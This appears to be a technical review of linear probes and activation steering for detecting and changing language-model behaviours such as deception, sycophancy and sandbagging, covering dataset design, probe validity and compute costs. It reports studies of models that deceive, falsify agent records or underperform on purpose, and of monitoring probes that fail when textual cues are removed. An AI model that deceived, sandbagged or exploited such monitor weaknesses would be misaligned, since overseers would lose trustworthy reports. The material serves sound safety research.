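# Linear probes and activation steering for behavioural tendencies in language models

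## What a probe reads and what steering changes

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. For every word it processes, it computes long lists of internal numbers. A linear probe turns these numbers into a score for some behaviour, such as deception, refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Activation steering changes the numbers while the model is running, to make the behaviour more or less likely. Much of the interest in these techniques comes from AI safety, where a model's own words are weak evidence. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) note in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the reasoning behind its answer, and that a probe costs a fraction of what it costs to run a second model as a monitor.

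### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which start by splitting their input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. For example, "cat" might be token 1777 (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). The model then uses a lookup table to replace that number with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), this list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

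The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a small model such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token's vector alone. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that after layer $\ell$ the token's vector is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell$$

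where $h_0$ is the vector from the lookup table and $u_k$ is everything that layer $k$ added. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer, $h_\ell$, is an activation. After the last layer a final matrix converts the sum into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one, perhaps "sleeps" after "cat", appends it to the text and starts again.

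Elhage and colleagues stress that the stream does no processing of its own. Layers read from it by taking weighted sums of its entries and write to it by addition. What one layer writes stays there until another layer removes it. Probing and steering use the same two operations. Both use a direction $d$, a vector of the same length as the activation $h$. A probe reads by computing the dot product $d \cdot h$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Steering writes by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

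For example, let $h = (2, -1, 3)$ and $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The score is $0.6 \times 2 + 0 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$. Steering with strength 2 adds $2d$ to $h$, giving $(3.2, -1, 4.6)$, which scores 5.6, exactly 2 higher. The score along a perpendicular direction, such as $(0.8, 0, -0.6)$, is −0.2 both before and after steering. Steering can therefore raise the score along one direction in the stream without changing the score along any perpendicular direction. However, the later layers are not linear, so this arithmetic cannot determine what text the model produces.

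Linear probes and activation steering rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a model represents a concept such as deception or refusal as a direction in its activations. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is assumed to be present. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) adds that an activation is a weighted sum of many such directions.

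In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has its own direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version is almost certainly false, since models lay out the days of the week in a circle, for instance, but *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues for steering without relying on it. Lee and colleagues also describe a formulation that separates the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. Success at measuring a concept does not establish that adding a vector can change it, or vice versa.

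### What a high score may stand for

When a deception probe gives a passage a high score, the score may reflect deception in the text that any careful reader could detect, the model's own state as it processes the text, or what the model is about to do. People easily confuse these interpretations, but each requires different evidence.

*AgentDecept* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of probes that pick up a property of the text. Its probes detect when an AI agent running on Google's Gemini falsifies something, but they read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes Gemini's transcripts afterwards. They must therefore be detecting falsification as it appears in the transcript, not Gemini's internal state.

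When the same model supplies both the text and the activations, the usual check is a classifier that sees only the words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both always guessing the more common label and a classifier that uses only the prompt's word counts. If guessing gets 60%, the word-count classifier gets 78% and the probe gets 81%, the probe adds 3 points, not 21. This test is lenient because word counts miss most of what word order conveys, so a probe can pass it by picking up meaning that is plain in the text.

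The best evidence that a probe can read the model's own state comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026). The researchers computed directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories whose characters feel them. They then wrote a message from a user who has taken Tylenol, feels great, has no more pain and wants help getting more. They varied only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. The scores showed no clear difference in early layers, but in late layers the score for "terrified" rose with the larger dose. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the score was not tracking the emotion the user expressed, and a one-digit change would give a classifier based on word counts almost no information. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the score as the model's assessment of the situation.

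Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion scores before a reply predict the scores during it. They used eight prompts in which the user's mood differs from the mood of a sensible reply, and had the model write 20 tokens for each. Scores at the last token before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with scores in the reply, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For scores at the end of the user's message, the correlation was 0.59. Eight prompts is a small sample, and 20 tokens covers only a short stretch of text.

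Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, fitted linear probes to Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the final token of the prompt to predict what the model would have done by the end of its output. The probes could abstain when their confidence was low. When they did predict whether the model would answer or decline, they were right more than 90% of the time. They made predictions for 83% of a set of malicious and harmless requests, 44% of one set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and just over 15% of another.

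The 83% is somewhat suspect because the model had instructions to refuse malicious requests, so a probe could predict refusals merely by recognising such requests. The forecasts also became less accurate as outputs grew longer, and the probes failed to predict whether an answer would be correct.

A model may not have made some decisions by the end of the prompt. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that must decide whether to act or hold back, probes on activations from before the written reasoning did only modestly better than a text-only classifier, but probes on activations from after it did substantially better. Probes can often predict a coarse choice, such as refusing or complying, without being able to predict the sentence that carries it out. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes for predicting later tokens in ordinary text became less accurate with each additional token of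 distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than word frequencies.

### From one score to a tendency

A behavioural tendency is a model's disposition to act in a certain way across many inputs. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) calls this a "propensity" and contrasts it with capability. More capability never hurts on a task, but a tendency can be harmful when it is too strong or too weak. For example, a model's risk aversion can be so low that it gambles or so high that it cannot act.

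A probe scores one input at a time, so it does not measure a tendency directly. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) distinguishes a property of the current run from the distribution of behaviour over future runs. In *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026), for example, the model writes four answers to each prompt. A probe that sees only the prompt has to give all four the same score, even if one is deceptive and three are not. At best, that score tracks how often the model is deceptive on that prompt.

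Estimating a tendency takes many prompts. Researchers run the model on them, score its answers and report an average or a rate. If a model answers 400 different prompts and 24 of the answers are deceptive, the estimated rate is 6%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94 / 400}$, or about 1.2 percentage points. The true rate for prompts of that kind is probably between 4% and 8%.

Adding more prompts to a benchmark does not help if they cover too narrow a range. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise aggregate rates for depending on the mix of situations in the benchmark, and *EigenBench* (2025) suggests how much a prompt can matter. It scored five models on value alignment, each under five persona prompts, such as a utilitarian or a corporate one. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the model 21%. The 21% is evidence that models do have dispositions of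 their own, but a rate measured under a single system prompt may still depend mostly on the prompt.

### How to tell whether a probe is any good

The most common measure of a probe's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a deception probe gives three deceptive texts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest texts scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare probes whose scores are on different scales.

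Acting on a score also requires a threshold, which determines the false-positive rate, the share of harmless examples that the probe flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe above flags two of the three deceptive texts and one in three honest ones, a false-positive rate of 33%.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its false-positive rate is kept low. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has an AUROC of 0.979, but it catches 56.8% of falsified transcripts at a 2% false-positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. If a monitor caught 57% of falsified turns and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, then in 10,000 turns, 100 of them falsified, it would catch 57 and raise 198 false alarms. More than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong, and it would flag 2.55% of turns when the true rate is 1%. Anyone who uses a probe to estimate a tendency has to correct for both missed cases and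 false alarms.

All these figures depend on the test data. Test data are out of distribution when they differ in kind from the data the probe was trained on. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, trained sycophancy probes on conversations about cities, translations, companies and general claims, then tested them on arithmetic, where the user holds a false belief such as 18 − 12 = 5. A probe that had learned some quirk of the conversations about cities could do very well on more of them and fail on arithmetic.

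### Where the two methods come from

Linear probes began with image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers in networks that label photographs. They compared the probes to thermometers because probes take readings at many points without changing the network. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than the photograph itself, but they hold it in a form that a linear classifier can use. Linear probes still measure how well a linear classifier can use the information in a layer.

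Work on language models began with truthfulness. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) found a direction for truth without labels, by requiring that a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on hidden activations to tell true statements from false ones. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes this classifier as a small network with three hidden layers, so it was not linear, though people often cite it as an early probe of this kind. Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* found evidence that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements linearly.

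Researchers developed steering alongside probing. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found that probes on LLaMA-7B distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model produced true answers. They then shifted the outputs of selected attention heads in the truthful direction. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, this raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a related model, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

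In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted a model's activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the residual stream. The model had completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but with this change it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues averaged such differences over hundreds of matched pairs to steer seven behaviours, including sycophancy, in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

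Work on a given behaviour now tends to follow the same order. Researchers write examples with and without the behaviour, run them through the model, store the activations, fit a probe and test it on a different kind of data. They then steer the model by choosing a direction, adding it to the activations at some strength, and checking whether the behaviour changed and what else changed with it. Finally, they test whether the whole procedure works on other models, and whether an existing probe or steering vector can be reused on them without starting again.

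## Writing labelled examples of a behaviour

Researchers fit a probe to texts they have labelled as showing a behaviour or not. They usually write these texts in contrastive pairs, where the two texts are as alike as possible except that only one shows the behaviour. The probe may learn any consistent difference between the two groups, so most of the work goes into removing every difference other than the behaviour.

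Suppose an activation has three entries, which reflect a text's topic, behaviour and length. (Real activations don't separate these properties so neatly.) A pair of texts about whales might give (5, 3, 2) with the behaviour and (5, 1, 1) without it, and a pair about Pluto might give (−2, 4, 3) and (−2, 2, 2). Subtracting the second activation from the first gives (0, 2, 1) for both pairs. Topic cancels out because both texts in a pair share it, but length remains because the text with the behaviour is longer in each pair. A probe fitted to these pairs would therefore partly detect length.

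### The detection mask

Researchers also decide which tokens of each text the probe may use, a set called the detection mask. In one deception example from Bajwa and Poesio, the mask covers 7 of 56 tokens. The other 49 include a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) describing the assistant as either honest or deceptive. If the mask included that prompt, the probe could distinguish the two cases just by detecting the word "deceptive".

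Tokens left out of the mask can still influence the activations inside it, because attention carries information from the system prompt into later tokens. The design depends on this, since identical words would otherwise have identical activations. But it also means that a mask cannot guarantee that the probe detects an intention to deceive rather than a trace of the instruction.

Several studies have measured how much probes depend on text that gives the behaviour away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out system prompts and written reasoning that revealed the behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The sandbagging probe had an AUROC of 0.89 on unfiltered text, but only 0.51, close to chance, on models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it.

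The cue that gives away an example's label can be very small. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe*, describes a probe meant to detect whether a model is aware of being monitored. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the author removed a single tag from the prompt, but changed little when the author removed a random stretch of the same length.

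*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes of malicious intent, from 1.0 to below 0.10, after highly predictive words were removed. A score that low is far worse than guessing. It means the probes ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, so the remaining words must have pointed towards the wrong answer. The result shows that the probes relied on vocabulary, but it doesn't show how much they could detect without it.

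### Same answer, different instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built each pair from one true fact and two instructions. In one text the user asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other a dishonest person. Both texts have the same reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest animal on earth." The mask covers all but the last five tokens of the reply, so it ends while the sentence could still turn out true or false. Bajwa and Poesio use the same design but put the instruction in the system prompt.

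Bajwa and Poesio call such labels context-defined, because only the context of the answer differs. A classifier given only the words inside the mask could do no better than chance. However, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction, or the kind of situation it suggests, without learning anything about deception. The training texts contain no deception, since the model did not write the sentence and the sentence is true.

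Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found signs of this problem. Their probe scored honest replies in scenarios involving deception much higher than replies in ordinary chats. One of its highest scores went to an employee who admits to overstating his role in a project. The researchers suspect that the probe responds partly to whether a scenario has anything to do with deception.

They also trained a probe on the model's own honest and deceptive answers in scenarios where it plays a character with a reason to lie. The scenario alone does not reveal the label, because both kinds of answer come from such scenarios. But this probe was much worse at distinguishing deceptive answers from ordinary chat, perhaps because its training data contained no ordinary chat. A probe that has to distinguish deceptive answers from both ordinary chat and honest answers in these scenarios probably needs both as negative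 examples.

### Requests with high and low stakes

Researchers cannot always use the same words in both examples of a pair. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. In one of their pairs, the high-stakes text is an urgent request for help assessing whether a dam will fail, with lives at risk, and the low-stakes text is a question about what features to include in a park that everyone will love. The two differ in topic, urgency and mood as well as stakes, so subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels very little.

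McKenzie and colleagues varied and filtered their examples instead. When they first asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for examples, it relied on particular words to convey the stakes. They then had it invent situations and write several requests for each, in four languages, four tones and four lengths from about 20 to 200 words. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped texts rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. They also used a classifier based on word frequencies to find and remove texts dominated by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

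One low-stakes example in the set is a melodramatic plea to stop arguing about where to have dinner while everyone "starves". A probe that had only learned to detect alarmed language would mislabel it as high-stakes. The researchers also filtered ambiguous cases out of their test data, so their results provide little evidence about borderline requests.

The mask for this behaviour has to keep tokens from the whole conversation because any part of it can reveal the stakes. Bajwa and Poesio, who reused the data, left out only the formatting tokens, such as those that mark the end of a turn. These made up 53% of the tokens in a training text and were the same in both classes, so including them would have diluted the average.

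### Same claim, different replies

For *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) wrote sycophancy pairs in which the user's message stays the same and the reply changes. In one pair, a geography professor says he believes Bishkek is in Germany and asks where the model believes it is. The sycophantic reply places Bishkek in Germany, and the candid one places it in Kyrgyzstan. Bajwa and Poesio's mask for these pairs covers only the reply.

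The user is a professor because the researchers also study praise, and a maths professor doesn't deserve to be called brilliant for working out 18 − 12. They also kept only questions whose answers the model knew, because a wrong reply to any other question might reflect ignorance. To pass this test, the model had to give the correct answer in at least 40 of 50 attempts when the user gave no opinion, and the correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as any other.

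These labels are content-defined, because the answers themselves differ. The probe can therefore learn any feature of the answer that goes with the label, and the sycophancy pairs contain two such features. A sycophantic reply agrees with the user, and it is false. To separate sycophancy from both, a dataset needs all four combinations of claim and reply:

| User's claim about 18 − 12 | Model's reply | Correct label | Label from a probe that detects agreement | Label from a probe that detects falsehood |
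|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | sycophantic | sycophantic | sycophantic |
| 5 | 6 | not sycophantic | not sycophantic | not sycophantic |
| 6 | 6 | not sycophantic | **sycophantic** | not sycophantic |
| 6 | 5 | not sycophantic | not sycophantic | **sycophantic** |

If the data contain only the first two rows, all three probes look perfect. The third row is genuine agreement, where the user is right. It belongs among the negatives because it is the only row that shows when a probe is detecting agreement instead of the target behaviour.

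The share of genuine agreements among the negative examples also affects a probe's score. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data, that share is 29%. A probe that detected only agreement would rank sycophantic replies above the other 71% of negatives and tie with the genuine agreements. With ties counted as half, its AUROC would be 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855, close to the 0.879 that their best probe scored on unfamiliar arithmetic questions. A better test compares sycophantic replies with genuine agreements alone, where a probe that detects only agreement would score 0.5. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not run this test.

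Their data also have no equivalent of the fourth row, because every candid reply is true. A probe that detected false statements could therefore score a perfect 1 without using what the user had said. Vennemeyer and colleagues include the fourth-row case in their labelling scheme.

Good negative examples may not help if the probe reads the wrong layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was about 0.99 in early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25. The two kinds of agreement would therefore be hard to tell apart with an early-layer probe.

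### One word for several behaviours

Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that the direction for sycophantic praise was nearly perpendicular to both agreement directions at every layer. The follow-up *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) divides praise into praise of the person, the process and the outcome, and finds that most sycophantic praise is of the outcome. A dataset made up of replies that call the user brilliant would therefore leave out outcome praise, the most common kind.

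Even sycophantic agreement may not be a single behaviour. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separate factual sycophancy, in which a model first corrects a false claim and then gives in, from opinion sycophancy, in which it first stays neutral and then adopts the user's opinion. They wrote 3,000 conversations of each type, in which the user pushes back with one of ten stock phrases, and let the model under study write the final reply. After labelling and balancing, each dataset had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples. Probes trained on one type and tested on the other gave very different results in two models:

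| Model | Probe trained on | AUROC on factual sycophancy | AUROC on opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The factual and opinion types share most of their representation in Gemma but much less in Llama. Steering also showed this difference. The steering vectors for the two types had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Gemma, either vector changed the rate of either type by 63 to 82 percentage points. In Llama, the factual rate changed by 22 points with the factual vector and 11 with the opinion vector, while the opinion rate changed by 59 points with the opinion vector and 19 with the factual vector.

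The Llama probe trained on both types of sycophancy did well on each, but the two types could still be different. If one lies along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), a probe with the direction (1, 1) detects both. Separating them was more useful for steering. With a limit on how many replies could fit neither label, a single combined vector lowered Llama's factual sycophancy to 11% and its opinion sycophancy to 14% at best. Two separate vectors, each with its own strength, lowered them to 9% and 7%. Baez and colleagues matched their examples on topic, phrasing and length, but warn that other differences between the datasets probably remain.

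Deception may also need to be divided into types. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on the honest-or-dishonest design, varying the instructions, facts, layers and masks. In Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content. But the low figure for facts is weak evidence for this, because both examples in a pair contain the same fact, which therefore can't help predict the label.

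Natarajan and colleagues then wrote targeted pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Across ten test sets, the generic pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single pair, chosen in advance, reached 0.721. Picking the best targeted pair for each test set gave 0.797, but this is an upper bound because the researchers chose those pairs after seeing the results.

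A fairer test used new examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the generic one for 12 kinds and ranked among the top three for 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. Targeted instructions seem to help when researchers know what kind of deception they are looking for, though many probes also responded to other kinds.

### Who writes the text

The sentence about the blue whale is off-policy because the researchers supplied it and fed it to the model as if the model had written it. On-policy text is text the model wrote itself. Off-policy text gives researchers control, since they can repeat a sentence exactly or fill in all four rows of the sycophancy table, and it can cover behaviours that a model rarely shows. On-policy text is closer to what a monitor will read, but it takes more work to generate, and someone has to work out what the model did.

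Off-policy data create an extra shortcut when different authors write the positives and the negatives. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested sandbagging detectors that use embeddings, vectors that summarise a text. The detectors had learned to recognise the author, so they caught 89% of sandbagging when the texts came from a mixture of models but only 2% when the same model had written both the honest and the deceptive texts.

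With that shortcut removed, probes trained off-policy can still work on a model's own text. Goldowsky-Dill et al. and Natarajan et al. both trained on supplied facts and tested on the model's own replies, with results ranging from near-perfect to worse than guessing. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) report that probes trained only on synthetic reasoning also worked on the model's own reasoning, but these probes took a learned summary of the activations as input rather than the activations themselves.

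On-policy training does not guarantee a better probe either. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on the model's own roleplay answers, it did slightly better than the off-policy probe on an insider-trading test and significantly worse on sandbagging. They suggest the off-policy probe did better on sandbagging because its training pairs, like the sandbagging test, instruct the model to lie. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of who wrote the answers, but similarity between training and test situations appears to matter at least as much.

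In a larger study, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples, mostly from models that lied in 12 kinds of situation, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect their own lies. AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. This suggests that training a detector on a model's own lies is not enough for it to generalize to other kinds of lie, although linear probes might behave differently from these detectors, which were whole language models.

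Labelling a model's own text is also difficult. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels on review. They had at first counted a model as sycophantic whenever its answer moved towards the user's opinion, although many of these shifts were probably random. Asking a model for a neutral reply does not reliably produce a negative example. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's "neutral" replies already leaned towards sycophancy. Instead of a pair of replies, they used a scale of seven, asking the model to rewrite its reply three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so.

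A sensible compromise is to train on a large controlled set and add a few realistic examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 examples from the intended setting clearly improved their probes, and that the synthetic data still helped when they had 256.

### A checklist for judging a dataset

1. Does the label cover one behaviour? Train a probe on each sub-type and test it on the others before merging them.
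2. Does any text give the label away? Remove suspicious tags and phrases, and compare the fall in AUROC with the fall from removing random text of the same length.
3. How well does a word-count classifier do on the tokens inside the mask? With context-defined labels it should do no better than guessing. With content-defined labels, its score is the one to beat.
4. Do both classes match in author, length, style and format? In multiple-choice data, check the answer letters as well. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) splits its training answers evenly between A and B.
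5. Do the negatives include the harmless behaviour that looks most like the target, such as genuine agreement? Calculate a separate AUROC against those examples.
6. Could the model have done otherwise? A false answer is evidence of deception or sycophancy only if the model knows the true one.
7. Has a person checked a random sample of the labels? In Baez and colleagues' check of 100 examples, a human annotator agreed with GPT-5's labels 88% of the time.
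8. Does the test set contain the model's own text from situations like those in which the probe will run?

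## Collecting activations and what it costs

Once the labelled examples are ready, researchers run them through the model and save the activations they need. The costs come from generating any text the model must write itself, running the forward pass that produces the activations, storing and loading them, labelling the texts, and fitting the probe. Generation and labelling tend to cost the most, and fitting a linear probe usually costs the least. Most practical problems come from the size of the activations.

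### The forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a text through the model's layers. For each token, nearly every parameter (a number the model learned in training) takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The number of operations is therefore about

$$C \approx 2NT$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the total number of tokens. Ten thousand texts of 500 tokens come to 5 million tokens. On a model with 8 billion parameters they need $2 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 5 \times 10^6 = 8 \times 10^{16}$ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for this work, gets through them in 200 seconds if it sustains 400 teraflops, or $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second.

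Running the same texts through a 70B model takes $7 \times 10^{17}$ operations, about 29 minutes of one chip's time. But at 2 bytes per parameter the model takes up 140 GB, which is more than the 80 GB of memory an H100 typically has. McKenzie and colleagues used two H100s to compute activations for Llama-3.3-70B.

The formula leaves out a part of attention that grows with the length of the text, because attention compares each token with all the tokens before it. McKenzie and colleagues include it in their estimate for a single text of $S$ tokens:

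$$C \approx S\,(2N + 2LdS)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width, the number of entries in an activation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the second term adds 0.8% at 500 tokens and 6.6% at 4,000, and it equals the first term at about 61,000. The simple formula is accurate enough for conversations, but its estimates are far too low for long documents or AI agent transcripts.

Real runs take longer than either formula's estimate because chips are partly idle when batches are small or when the software pads short texts to the length of the longest one in the batch. But a run can stop at the highest layer the probe reads, which saves about half the computation for a probe at layer 16 of 32.

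### How much space activations take up

The storage needed, in bytes, is

$$B = T \times L \times d \times b$$

where $L$ now counts only the layers saved and $b$ is the number of bytes per entry, usually 2. One layer of the 8B model has a width of 4,096, so the 5 million tokens fill $5 \times 10^6 \times 4{,}096 \times 2$ bytes, or 41 GB. All 32 layers fill 1.3 TB. As plain English text, the same tokens take up about 20 MB, so the activations from a single layer are some 2,000 times bigger than the text they came from.

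The 70B model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. This table compares the two models for different choices of what to save:

| Saved for 10,000 texts of 500 tokens | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, all layers | 1.3 TB | 6.6 TB |
| Every token, one layer | 41 GB | 82 GB |
| Every tenth token, five layers | 20 GB | 41 GB |
| One average per text, all layers | 2.6 GB | 13 GB |
| One average per text, one layer | 82 MB | 164 MB |

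Disk space is cheap. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of datasets and activations with a cloud provider for less than $10 a month. At that rate, the 6.6 TB would cost under $160 a month.

Loading is the harder problem. A disk that reads 2 GB a second needs 20 seconds for the 41 GB and about 55 minutes for the 6.6 TB. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that loading was the slower step even with small files. They joined all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B into one vector of 131,072 numbers per text, at 4 bytes each, so 1,000 texts took about 500 MB. Loading these vectors took longer than comparing them with those of several hundred reference texts, because the comparison is a single matrix multiplication.

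### Generating the text

Off-policy examples need only a forward pass, but the model has to generate on-policy examples one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU reads all the model's parameters from its memory. An 8B model's parameters take up 16 GB, and an H100 reads about 3.35 TB a second, so each token takes about 5 milliseconds. Generating 5 million tokens one after another would take more than six and a half hours.

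The chip can use the same read for many texts at once. With 64 texts in progress, the time falls to about six minutes at best. Inference engines such as vLLM get much of their speed from this batching. In practice, generation time depends mostly on how long the answers are and how well the software batches them.

Generating text took the most compute in Bakker and Louizos's experiments. They allowed up to 50 new tokens for multiple-choice questions, 800 for replies to possibly harmful requests and 4,096 for maths solutions. They generated text once for each model and dataset, then reused the activations for nearly every later experiment.

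Limiting the length of replies saves compute but can make the labels less reliable. Bakker and Louizos had weak results in an early trial of a safety probe and later identified a low length limit as the likely cause. Many replies were cut off partway through, so the labels, which came from Meta's Llama Guard, could depend on features of an unfinished reply that the activations barely reflected.

The rarer a behaviour is, the more replies researchers need to collect enough examples of it. Bakker and Louizos had a small model answer every available prompt, then chose 1,000 prompts, favouring those that had led to unsafe answers. Even so, only 3.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to one of the two sets were unsafe. At that rate, collecting 500 unsafe replies would mean generating and labelling nearly 14,000 replies.

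Collecting activations from reasoning models takes even more compute. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tracked how activations change while a model works through a problem. They ran 11 models five times on each of 1,500 problems in programming, maths and logic, producing 82,500 solutions of up to 32,768 tokens each. Generation and extraction took several weeks to months on three H100s and some smaller chips. The main bottleneck was saving activations during generation, which slowed the models substantially.

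It is often faster to generate the text with a fast engine, save only the text, and then run each finished solution through the model in a single forward pass. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so this pass gives the same activations apart from small rounding differences. If a 32B model wrote 7,500 solutions averaging 10,000 tokens, this pass would take under four hours on one H100 at 400 teraflops, by the longer formula. Generating the text still takes as much compute, but saving activations no longer slows it down.

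### Getting activations out of the software

Most researchers run open models in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. PyTorch lets them attach a hook, a small function that copies a layer's output each time the layer runs. The widely used Transformers library can also return the activations of every layer at once, which is convenient but uses a lot of memory. For a batch of 32 texts of 500 tokens each on the 8B model, the activations take about 4 GB for all layers and 131 MB for one layer.

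The same layer number can refer to different activations in different studies. McKenzie and colleagues read the residual stream before a layer's normalisation step, which rescales the activation as it enters the layer. Gjølbye and colleagues read it after the layer has finished. Since the input to layer 31 is the output of layer 30, two studies that both report "layer 31" may have used activations one layer apart. Some software also numbers layers from zero. Anyone reusing a published probe needs to know exactly where its activations were taken, because a direction fitted at one layer may work less well at the next.

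Activations are harder to collect from inference engines, which are built mainly to return text quickly. For *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) wrote their own extraction code on top of vLLM and released it. Their probe, a small transformer rather than a linear classifier, detects incorrect steps in a model's reasoning. They trained it on about 32,000 solutions without changing the model's own parameters.

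GPU time depended heavily on which internal data they extracted. One probe took about 4 hours on an Nvidia GH200 with activations from all layers, but about 32 hours with attention weights and the model's next-token scores. Attention weights record how much each token draws on each earlier token, so a full map for 500 tokens has 250,000 entries for every attention head. Fast methods such as Flash Attention avoid storing this full map, so software that has to return it cannot use them.

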